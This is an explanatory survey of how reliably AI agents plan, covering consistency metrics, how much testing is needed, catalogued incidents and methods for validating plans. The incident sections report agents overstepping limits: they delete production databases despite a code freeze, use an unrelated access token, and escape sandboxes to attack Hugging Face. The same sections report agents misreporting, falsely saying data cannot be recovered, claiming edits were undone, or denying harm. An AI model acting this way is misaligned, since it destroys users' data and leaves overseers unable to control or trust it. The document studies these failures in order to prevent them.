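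Whether the error rate rises or falls during real tasks is unknown. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from their review that failures compound nonlinearly with task length, but this is true of every model described here, so it doesn't settle the question. The uncertainty matters most at high reliability, where the curves diverge most. According to Ord, Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's does, and both fit the data about equally well.

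### Repeated runs of the same task

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request many times, so one success is not enough. τ-bench popularised a measure called pass^*k*, the chance that all of *k* runs of a task succeed. The more common pass@*k* is the chance that at least one does. If every run succeeded independently with probability *p*, then

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ and pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

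An agent with an 80% success rate would have a pass^5 of 33% and a pass@5 of 99.97%. Pass@5 describes an agent's usefulness only if something, such as a validator, can pick out the run that worked.

Researchers estimate pass^*k* for each task and average the results. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. With six successes in eight runs, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain no failure, so the pass^2 estimate is 54%.

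The average success rate does not determine how often all five runs of a task succeed (pass^5) or how often at least one does (pass@5), because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose GPT-5 always solves a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. Its average is 50%, with a pass^5 of 34% and a pass@5 of 66%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, the figures would be 3% and 97%. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, when about 60% would be expected if runs were independent. This consistency partly helps users, who can learn to avoid the kinds of task that always fail.

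*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study of consistency. It covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which all now have successors. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

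They scored consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. All 15 models scored low, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where possible. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied their order, which is a particular risk in planning because reordering steps can leave a precondition unmet. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also changed many models' results.

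Overall, the researchers found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. However, their consistency score can be misleading, because an agent that always fails scores a perfect 1. If an older model fails a task in all five runs and a newer one succeeds in four of five, the score for that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although most users would prefer the newer model. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Pass^*k* avoids the problem because it is high only when an agent succeeds consistently.

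### How many clean trials are enough

An agent that has never failed in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n*, or about 3/*n*. The exact formula gives these numbers:

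| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the requirement for 0.1% from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700.

Most agent tests are far too small to measure very low failure rates. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks would still be compatible with a failure rate of 11%. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon partly because that would require many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell apart the tiny failure rates that the competing curves predict.

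Testing steps individually doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. For a 50-step plan to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step must have a failure rate of about 0.002%. Showing that takes 150,000 steps without a failure, the same number as in 3,000 complete plans. Testing steps separately would also miss errors that appear only in longer tasks.

Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't help much either, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. The trials have to cover the range of requests the agent will get in use, and the checker has to catch the failures. If it misses half of them, 3,000 apparently clean trials show only that the failure rate is below 0.2%. A clean record from the model judge in Im's study, which passed at least 10 of the 11 forbidden database changes, would mean very little. The bound also applies only to the agent that was tested, so a developer who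 switches to a new model can't assume it still holds.

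## Documented cases of agents acting on invalid plans

Since 2025, users have reported agents that deleted live databases, overwrote documents and sent the wrong amount of money during ordinary work. In most of the well-documented cases, the harm came from a single step that relied on false information, acted on the wrong target or did something the user had forbidden. Some cases became serious only because the agent had access it did not need or the step could not be undone. Researchers have collected hundreds of these reports, which are good evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often agents fail.

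In the reconstructions below, what an agent "believed" means only the facts that its actions or messages took for granted.

### A folder that did not exist

The July 2025 case in which Gemini CLI lost a user's files is the easiest to reconstruct, because the user, product manager Anuraag Gupta, published what he describes as the full session record. He asked the agent to rename the directory it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent correctly replied that it could not rename a directory from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. This plan would have worked if the agent had succeeded in creating the folder.

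The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When the Windows `move` command is given a destination that doesn't exist, it renames the file instead of moving it. Each file therefore took the name of the missing folder and overwrote the previous file with that name. With three files, A, B and C, and a folder called "new", the sequence would be:

| Step | What the agent believed | What was true |
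|---|---|---|
| Create "new" | "new" is an empty folder | There is no such folder |
| Move A to "new" | A is in the folder | A is now a file named "new" |
| Move B to "new" | A and B are in the folder | B is now named "new", and A is gone |
| Move C to "new" | All three are in the folder | C is now named "new", and A and B are gone |

However many files there were, only the last one survived.

In the formal model, an action whose precondition is false changes nothing, but the real `move` command has a second, destructive effect when the folder is missing. A validator using that model would have rejected the first move, but Windows carried it out, so an agent can't rely on the computer to block a step whose precondition is false.

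The agent did not plan from the actual state of the directory. Listing the directory, a read-only operation, after the first step could have prevented the loss. Gupta identifies this missing check as the core fault. A version of `move` that refused to overwrite files would also have stopped the damage at the second file. Permissions were not the problem, since Gupta had asked the agent to move these files. A backup would have limited the harm but not prevented the error.

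The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* relies on Gupta's account and includes no reply from Google.

### A live database during a code freeze

In the same month, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Fortune reported that the agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the production database, the one behind the live site.

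Every command was technically possible. But if user approval is a precondition of every command that alters data, the plan was invalid from its first change, because the user had approved none of the changes.

The agent later wrote that it had panicked when some queries returned nothing, but this explanation is hard to verify because its other statements were unreliable. For example, it told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he then recovered the data himself. If he had accepted that answer, he might have lost the data permanently.

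No software enforced the freeze, which was only an instruction. The agent broke it, and could destroy live data only because its permissions wrongly allowed it to. Masad responded by changing the agent's access. The Stack quotes him as saying that Replit had started separating development databases from production ones that weekend. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions use a development database and can read production data only through a read-only copy.

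In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and their co-authors tested that explanation by rebuilding the incident. They gave agents a bug to fix during a code freeze, in a project whose test suite recreated a table in the production database, so running the tests to check the fix would wipe 1,206 records. In a control version, the tests used a temporary database. The five models wiped the records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 control sessions. Running tests on a production database is therefore enough to cause such a loss. Fortune's account mentions unauthorised commands but no test suite, so the original agent may have reached the data another way.

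### A production volume mistaken for a test one

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how the company lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time that now has successors. By Crane's account, it took these steps:

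1. While working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, it found that some credentials did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It used the token to delete the volume with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds.

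The third step of this plan worked as intended, and the fourth was technically possible. The agent believed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held production data. It had not checked which environments used the volume. Its instructions also prohibited destructive commands the user had not requested, so deleting even a staging volume would have been wrong.

Railway confirmed the deletion but disputed parts of Crane's account. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab responds that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but acknowledges that the process did not make the choice clear. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but a deletion made through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately.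 Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

The data loss was also temporary, though the disruption was real. When Crane wrote, a little over 30 hours after the deletion, the newest usable backup was three months old and rental firms were reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data and said the deletion had made the backups appear unavailable. Anyone who read only Crane's account would think that three months of bookings were permanently lost.

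Crane's title refers to a message from the agent stating that it had guessed and listing the rules it had broken. This explanation fits the commands, but the model generated it afterwards, in response to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

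### Blame that did not hold up

In October 2026, news sites published a disputed report that an agent had deleted a finished season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* attributed the claim to sources at the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said the agent had been given access to the production server, and included a denial from the broadcaster, TV4. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no involvement of AI. The backup had also failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the surviving raw footage, which delayed its launch until 2027.

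On the available evidence, this case was a human mistake made worse by a failed backup, so there is no agent's plan to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reported incidents against their most detailed sources and found that the sources contradicted two of the reports, including this one. They also corrected details in 76 others, usually a number, a date or the name of a model.

Sometimes the parties agree on what happened but disagree about the cause. News reports attributed an outage at Amazon's cloud service to a coding agent's decision to delete and recreate an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can choose a bad step and have the permissions to carry it out.

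### Three kinds of invalid step

The other cases in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues involve similar errors. In one, a user reported that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had destroyed documents while reorganising a folder. Apple's iCloud service had moved the documents' contents online and left empty placeholders on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals, as if the copies contained the documents. In another, Claude Code ran a command that destroyed the live cloud infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online learning site. In a third, OpenClaw, a personal assistant, deleted more than 200 emails after its user had told it only to suggest deletions. The conversation had grown so long that the software shortened it, which removed the instruction.

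The main cases can be sorted by what made the harmful step invalid:

| Case | Harmful step | What was wrong | Kind of error | What else failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Moving files | The folder did not exist | Failed precondition | Nothing prevented overwriting |
| Claude Cowork | Deleting the originals | The copies were empty | Failed precondition | The copies looked complete |
| PocketOS | Deleting a volume | It held production data | Wrong target | Excessive access, no immediate undo |
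| DataTalks.Club | Destroying infrastructure | It ran the live site | Wrong target | The agent could destroy live systems |
| Replit | Changing the database | The user had forbidden changes | Broken instruction | Development work could reach live data |
| OpenClaw | Deleting emails | The user wanted only suggestions | Broken instruction | The software dropped the instruction |

These three kinds of error can overlap, as in the PocketOS case, which also involved a violated instruction, but they require different checks. An agent can often discover a failed precondition by inspecting the environment just before it acts. A wrong target is harder to catch because the action's preconditions are still met. Any existing volume can be deleted, so a validator would accept the deletion unless the task description specified that this volume held production data and had to be preserved. Violating an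 instruction may leave no trace in the environment, so the instruction has to be stored where the agent cannot lose or override it.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case with several errors. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying any existing code. The paper quotes the developer's complaint that the agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting. The agent also added a software library that the service could not run, without checking first. The first error violated an instruction, and the second was a failed precondition. The developer reported that the agent then claimed to have undone its changes when it had not.

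A harmful plan can be valid in the strict sense. In another complaint, Claude Code set up cloud services for a small development dataset without checking the dataset's size or the services' prices. Six months later, the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Each action was possible and the services worked, so the plan was valid, though very poor, unless the developer had stated a budget.

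### When agents do not accept that a task is impossible

A much larger incident began with unsolvable tasks in July 2026, when OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from other systems. Wang and colleagues summarise METR's investigation, which found that agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat. One opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

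The agents should have reported that the task had no valid plan. Their search for another route was therefore partly a planning failure, but poor isolation let them reach other companies' systems.

Wang and colleagues could recreate only the first stage. They ran 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, and withheld a necessary decryption key from half of them. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. None of the 70 agents posted when the file listed a read-only copy instead. In a version whose prompt prohibited messages to other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted.

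### What the larger collections contain

Individual cases show how a failure unfolded, but famous ones may not be typical. Three studies from 2026 gathered reports systematically.

Al Hasan and Biswas searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and collected 16,586 problem reports about 13 widely used models and coding tools. They used three language models to narrow these to 789 candidates, and people then confirmed 547 as safety failures. The researchers rated 326 of them (60%) high or critical on a five-point scale. "Critical" means immediate and irreversible harm, such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code or the $2,400 bill. "High" means severe harm that takes extensive work to repair. Data loss occurred in 170 cases and security breaches in 101. The 547 also include failures that do not come from an invalid plan, such as false reports of success.

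*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyses 290 public reports of file-related problems with AI agents, mostly from GitHub, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Among the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total loss, 17% partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse. These figures include leaked passwords and keys, which cannot be made secret again, as well as deleted files.

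The same study helps separate bad plans from weak safeguards. The model's behaviour contributed to 168 of the 290 reports and the software that runs its commands contributed to 218, so at least 96 reports involved both. Of the 168, 130 involved a wrong action and 56 an instruction that the model did not follow. In 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context, as happened with OpenClaw. The count for the surrounding software probably exaggerates its role in actual losses, because it includes reports of weaknesses that had done no harm.

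The catalogue by Wang and colleagues is the broadest of the three, covering ten settings, including coding, payments and customer service. They checked sources and kept only cases in which the agent had chosen the harmful action, which left 199 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Only 72 caused harm in real use. Most of the rest were attacks that researchers had demonstrated or failures in companies' own tests.

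| Main cause | All 199 incidents | 72 with harm in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an attacker or other outside source | 82 | 2 |
| A powerful action without the usual human check | 27 | 21 |
| Going beyond the scope of the task | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | 25 | 23 |
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | 30 | 9 |

Actions on the wrong target account for 13% of the catalogue but 32% of the incidents that caused real harm. This difference reflects what researchers choose to demonstrate, since 76 of their 89 attacks hid instructions in material the agent would read. In real use, 62 of the 72 harmful incidents had no attacker.

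The categories do not exactly match the three kinds of invalid step, because the catalogue has no separate category for failed preconditions. Language models assigned each incident only one main cause, based on a summary. When another model reclassified the 72 real incidents without seeing the original labels, it chose the same cause for 55 of them, so a count such as 25 wrong targets could easily change by a few.

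### Testing whether the blamed cause was the real one

A report may name a cause without evidence that it mattered. Wang and colleagues tested this with 108 rebuilt incidents, nearly all of which had a control version without the hazard that the report blamed. Let *h* be the harm and *H* the hazard. For each model *M*, they estimated

τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)],

where do(*H*) means that the researchers put the hazard into the environment and do(¬*H*) means that they removed it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and one of 549 without it (0.2%), so τ is about 17.7 percentage points.

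The five models caused harm in 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. They were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (luna and sol). None was among the strongest models available when the paper appeared in November 2026. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilt incidents it could attempt, compared with 15 to 35% for the other five on the same incidents.

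Each of the five models acted on the wrong target in 17 to 21% of the relevant sessions. In sessions rebuilt from incidents where an agent broke an explicit instruction, the two GPT models never repeated the failure, while the other three did so 23 to 30% of the time. The wrong-target rates come from only 10 rebuilt incidents and the broken-instruction rates from only eight, with about three runs of each incident per model.

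The researchers switched off approval prompts and ran ten of the rebuilt incidents in two commercial products: Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI from OpenAI, using GPT-5.6-sol. Both products destroyed the iCloud documents in all three attempts and caused no harm in the other nine incidents. In the Replit case, the agents asked for permission before changing anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not make the iCloud error when run in the researchers' own agent software.

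Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5.6-sol to check 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for signs that the agents had noticed the danger. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard, although in 64 of them it had already received output that showed the hazard, such as a list of empty placeholders. More inspection would therefore not have been enough in those 64 sessions.

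Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. This suggests that an agent's surroundings matter more than the choice among similar models. Better models may still make a difference, because older or weaker models repeated 23 of the incidents that none of the five repeated.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

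The rates from the rebuilt incidents apply only to situations that contain a known hazard. An agent that wipes a shared database in half of such sessions may rarely meet one at work. The collections have a different problem, because they contain failures without the successful runs needed for comparison. Let *N* be the number of tasks that agents attempt, *q* the share that end in a harmful failure, and *r* the share of those failures that someone reports and researchers find. The number of incidents in a collection is then

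*R* = *N* × *q* × *r*.

Only *R* is known. The 25 wrong-target cases would amount to one in 40,000 if agents had attempted a million comparable tasks, or one in 40 million if they had attempted a billion. Both figures assume that every case became public, which is certainly false.

Growth in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. The catalogue contains 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. Assuming people reported the same share of failures in both years, the failure rate fell by almost 30% if use grew tenfold, but rose to about three and a half times its earlier level if use only doubled. Reporting has probably changed as well, since journalists and users look for more incidents after each famous one.

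The percentages within each collection are also unreliable estimates for failures in general. People have more reason to report a destroyed database than a misplaced file, which would inflate the 60% rated high or critical and the 40% that were unrecoverable. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the file reports that recorded when they noticed it, but someone who never discovers a missing file cannot report it. Al Hasan and Biswas found that more than 65% of their cases arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, but these may simply be the jobs that developers most often give to agents.

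The 547 failures are 3.3% of the 16,586 GitHub issues, not 3.3% of the tasks agents attempted. The issues are complaints, questions and requests, so more feature requests would lower the percentage without making any agent safer.

The catalogue's counts are also a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of its 199 incidents, OpenAI's in 50 and Google's in 22. Wang and colleagues suggest that these totals reflect how many users each company has and how openly they discuss problems. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include failures in the companies' own tests, so a company that tests more and publishes the results can look more dangerous than one that keeps its results private.

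## Catching and repairing invalid plans before they run

To stop an invalid plan before it does harm, the model can criticise its own plan, a validator can reject the plan with reasons, or the model can translate the task into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical planner. In 2023, a validator raised GPT-4's share of valid plans on Blocksworld tasks from 40% to 88%, while GPT-4's own criticism raised it only to 55%. Newer models are much better at criticising plans. But even a perfect validator can approve a harmful plan if its description of the task is wrong, so live systems that agents act on also need their own safeguards.

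### Self-critique

In self-critique, a model receives the task and its own plan and judges whether the plan is valid, usually giving reasons. If it rejects the plan, it uses the criticism to write a new one. This seemed promising because checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 criticise and rewrite its plans for 100 Blocksworld tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. GPT-4 approved 92 of the final plans, although 38 of those were invalid, and rejected only one valid plan.

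GPT-4 was too strict when it checked answers to other tasks. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) also tested two puzzles: colouring a network so that no two connected points match, and combining four numbers to make 24. In a separate test of its checking, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A loop that uses such a checker discards correct answers and often ends with a worse one.

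Google DeepMind researchers later got much better results from models that were not reasoning models either. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave the critic the rules of the domain and told it to take each action in turn, check its preconditions and write out the state that results. This is a validator's procedure, carried out in text. These are the success rates from both studies, with Gemini 1.5 Pro's critic taking a majority vote of five verdicts:

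| Model and task | First attempt | With self-critique | With a sound external checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld with misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-4, colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| GPT-4, making 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld with misleading names | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

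On 1,000 slightly larger Blocksworld tasks, self-critique raised Gemini's success rate from 56% to 80%, but the gain fell to about one point when Bohnet and colleagues removed the instruction to verify each action. The 2023 result therefore showed only that GPT-4 was a poor critic when simply asked for a verdict, not that self-critique can't work. Results also depended on the model. GPT-4o reached only 64%, and self-critique did not improve the smaller Gemma 2 27B's Blocksworld results. Most of the remaining errors were invalid plans that the critic had accepted.

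Reasoning models can check a plan step by step without such detailed instructions. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5's reasoning effort set to "low" when it reached the 99.6% accuracy as a judge of plans described earlier. But a model that judges plans well doesn't necessarily improve its own plans much by checking them. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash, a recent reasoning model, on 106 planning tasks. It solved 79 with a plain prompt to think step by step and 74 with a method that made it validate and revise its plans. With one run per task, a difference of five could be chance, but there is no sign of the large gains that Gemini 1.5 Pro made. A model that already checks its plan while reasoning probably has less to gain from checking it again. Adding a critic also did not help the older online agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested.

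Self-critique needs no formal description of the task, so developers can use it almost anywhere. Its main weakness is that the same model writes and checks the plan. If the model misreads a rule while writing the plan, it may well misread that rule again while checking.

### A model that proposes and checkers that reject

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* proposes a loop in which outside programs decide whether a plan is good enough:

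1. The language model receives the task and proposes a plan.
2. The system converts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. "Hard" checkers test preconditions, timing, resources and other requirements. "Soft" checkers, which may be language models, comment on matters such as style and the user's preferences.
4. If every hard checker accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt.
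5. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until one passes or the system reaches its limit.

A checker is sound if it never passes an invalid plan. If the hard checkers are sound and together cover every requirement, every plan that leaves the loop is valid, even if the model is poor, though a poor model makes the loop more likely to end without a plan. People help write the domain description once and help complete each request, but they don't take part in the rounds of revision, because that would take too much of their time and their prompts could steer the model towards an answer it had not found itself.

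When VAL checked its plans over at most 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of Blocksworld problems with misleading names, because it rarely proposed a valid plan. On TravelPlanner requests, checkers for the budget and other rules raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate about sixfold from 0.7%, but more than nine in ten requests still failed.

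It is less clear how much the checker should explain. Stechly and colleagues argue that the content of the feedback hardly matters. Their colouring task supports this, since GPT-4 solved 38% when told only that its answer was wrong and 37% when told the first error. But in Blocksworld, telling it the first error raised its score from 60% to 87%. Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 74% to 86%, on 50 tasks. Listing every error was no better than giving the first one in either Blocksworld test. Developers therefore have good reason to pass on the first failed precondition, which VAL already reports.

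The position paper acknowledges that a classical planner may be orders of magnitude more efficient than this loop on tasks it can solve. The loop is more useful when nobody has a complete formal description of the task but several partial checks exist. For a space mission, for example, one program might check power and another communications, and each can only report that it found no problems.

### How many tries, and how good a checker

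If a sound checker also recognises every valid plan, the chance of getting one within *k* independent tries is the pass@*k* introduced earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When 40% of proposals are valid, five independent tries produce at least one valid plan 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922), and 15 tries should almost never fail. Stechly and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 the same question repeatedly without feedback. Its success rate rose from 40% to only 68% after 15 tries and 72% after 25. The tries were not independent, because GPT-4 kept failing the same difficult tasks.

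An imperfect checker causes a different problem. Let *v* be the share of proposals that are valid, *t* the share of valid plans that the checker passes, and *f* the share of invalid plans that it passes. The share of accepted plans that are invalid is then

(1 − *v*) × *f* / [(1 − *v*) × *f* + *v* × *t*].

If 60% of a model's proposed plans are valid, and a checker passes 95% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones, then out of 1,000 proposals the checker passes 570 valid plans and 40 invalid ones. About 6.6% of the accepted plans (40/610) are therefore invalid. Asking for new proposals until one passes gives more tasks an accepted plan but leaves this share unchanged. Reducing it below 0.1% would require a checker that passes no more than about one in every 700 invalid plans.

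The same checker is much less useful on difficult tasks. If only 10% of proposals are valid, 49% of the accepted plans are invalid. If the task is unsolvable, every accepted plan is invalid, and each extra proposal makes the system more likely to return one. With 15 independent proposals, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

This probably explains an apparent contradiction in the GPT-4 results. GPT-4 approved only 19% of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans, but in 2023 it had approved 84% of the invalid plans that came out of the loop. If a task is too hard for GPT-4 and each bad plan has a 19% chance of approval, there is a 95% chance that GPT-4 approves one within 15 rounds. A developer who tests a checker on single plans will therefore underestimate how often the full loop approves a bad one.

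### Translating the task for a classical planner

In the third approach, the model writes PDDL instead of a plan, and a classical planner searches for the plan. The model no longer has to keep track of a long sequence of states, but it has to describe the task correctly.

Laule and colleagues' system, PDDLCoder, starts from an ordinary description that names the available actions but omits their preconditions and effects. The model writes the domain and problem files, then chooses which tools to use to improve them. VAL's parser reports syntax errors, the planner returns a plan or information about why it found none, and a second model criticises the plan. The model has up to 50 rounds. The researchers then ran each final plan in a simulator with the true rules, which the system had no access to.

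These are the results for the 106 tasks, all with DeepSeek v4 Flash. NL2Plan and VML_PDDL are earlier translation methods, which the researchers adapted:

| Method | Unreadable PDDL | Planner found no plan | Plan failed | Valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 (34.9%) |
| Planning directly, step by step | – | – | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |

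Translation is therefore not automatically better than direct planning. The two older methods did considerably worse, mostly because they wrote files that the planner could not read. PDDLCoder also needs a capable model. It solved 65 tasks with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout. PDDLCoder read about 173,000 tokens per task on average, compared with 2,500 for direct planning, but it could handle larger problems, while direct planning solved none of the tasks with more than 100 objects.

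Jiang and colleagues use a similar loop with smaller models and at most five rounds of repair. In the delivery task with the missing connection, the planner's report shows that the truck cannot move, and the model adds the missing fact without rewriting the rest. The loop added little once the model had been trained on correct translations. Training raised the share of Llama 3.1-8B's readable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the loop then raised it only to 80.7%. For the other three models, the loop added between 2 and 8 points.

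The length of the translation can also be a problem. One sentence about 10,000 numbered blocks may need tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write a short Python program that generates the PDDL. With this method, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors on the main test, in which the number of objects grew but the descriptions stayed short.

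Splitting the translation into stages can also help. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) covers finding a series of reactions that produces a given molecule. No model succeeded when translating chemical notation directly into PDDL, but GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 all reached a 100% solve rate when the translation was done in stages.

### A correct plan for the wrong problem

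A classical planner guarantees that its plan is valid for the PDDL files it receives, but not that those files match what the user wants. Suppose a model translates the earlier request about the isolation patient but omits the goal that both beds must be clean. The planner returns "clean B, transfer the patient". This plan passes VAL's check because it reaches every goal in the file, but it leaves bed A dirty.

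Some translation errors are easy to notice, because a missing road or truck usually leaves the planner with no plan. Errors that make the task easier, such as a missing goal, a missing precondition or an extra starting fact, are more dangerous because the planner may find a plan immediately, with no sign of the mistake in its output. Weaker translators often make such errors. Among the faulty Blocksworld files from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that the Python study analysed, 64% contained extra starting facts and 57% lacked goals.

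Nine of the 104 plans that PDDLCoder produced failed in the simulator, although each was valid for the PDDL the model had written. The model that converted the plans into the simulator's format was right 98% of the time in a separate check, so it may have caused one or two of these failures. More than a quarter of the plans from the two older translation methods failed.

The share of files a planner can solve is a poor measure of success. Jiang and colleagues report that their fine-tuned Llama model with a planner scored 78% on Logistics, while Claude 4.6 scored 56% when it wrote plans directly. But they count any file from the model that the planner can solve as a success, which would include a file that sends the parcel to the wrong city. The true gap may therefore be smaller.

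PDDLCoder's critic is a partial remedy. It receives the original description and the plan but not the PDDL, so a plausible-looking file can't influence its judgement. In one domain, where a robot moves coloured rings between pegs, the translations often left out the rule that a ring under another ring cannot move. The critic can detect a plan that moves such a ring and have the main model correct the rules. PDDLCoder solved 95 of the 106 tasks with the critic and 73 without it. This is a much larger gain than DeepSeek got from validating its own direct plans, perhaps because the critic had a different kind of error to find.

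People can also write and check the domain file once, leaving the model to write only the problem file for each task. This prevents the model from misstating what the actions do, but it can still get the starting state or the goal wrong. *SokoBench* (2026) used this method for box-pushing puzzles and found it considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

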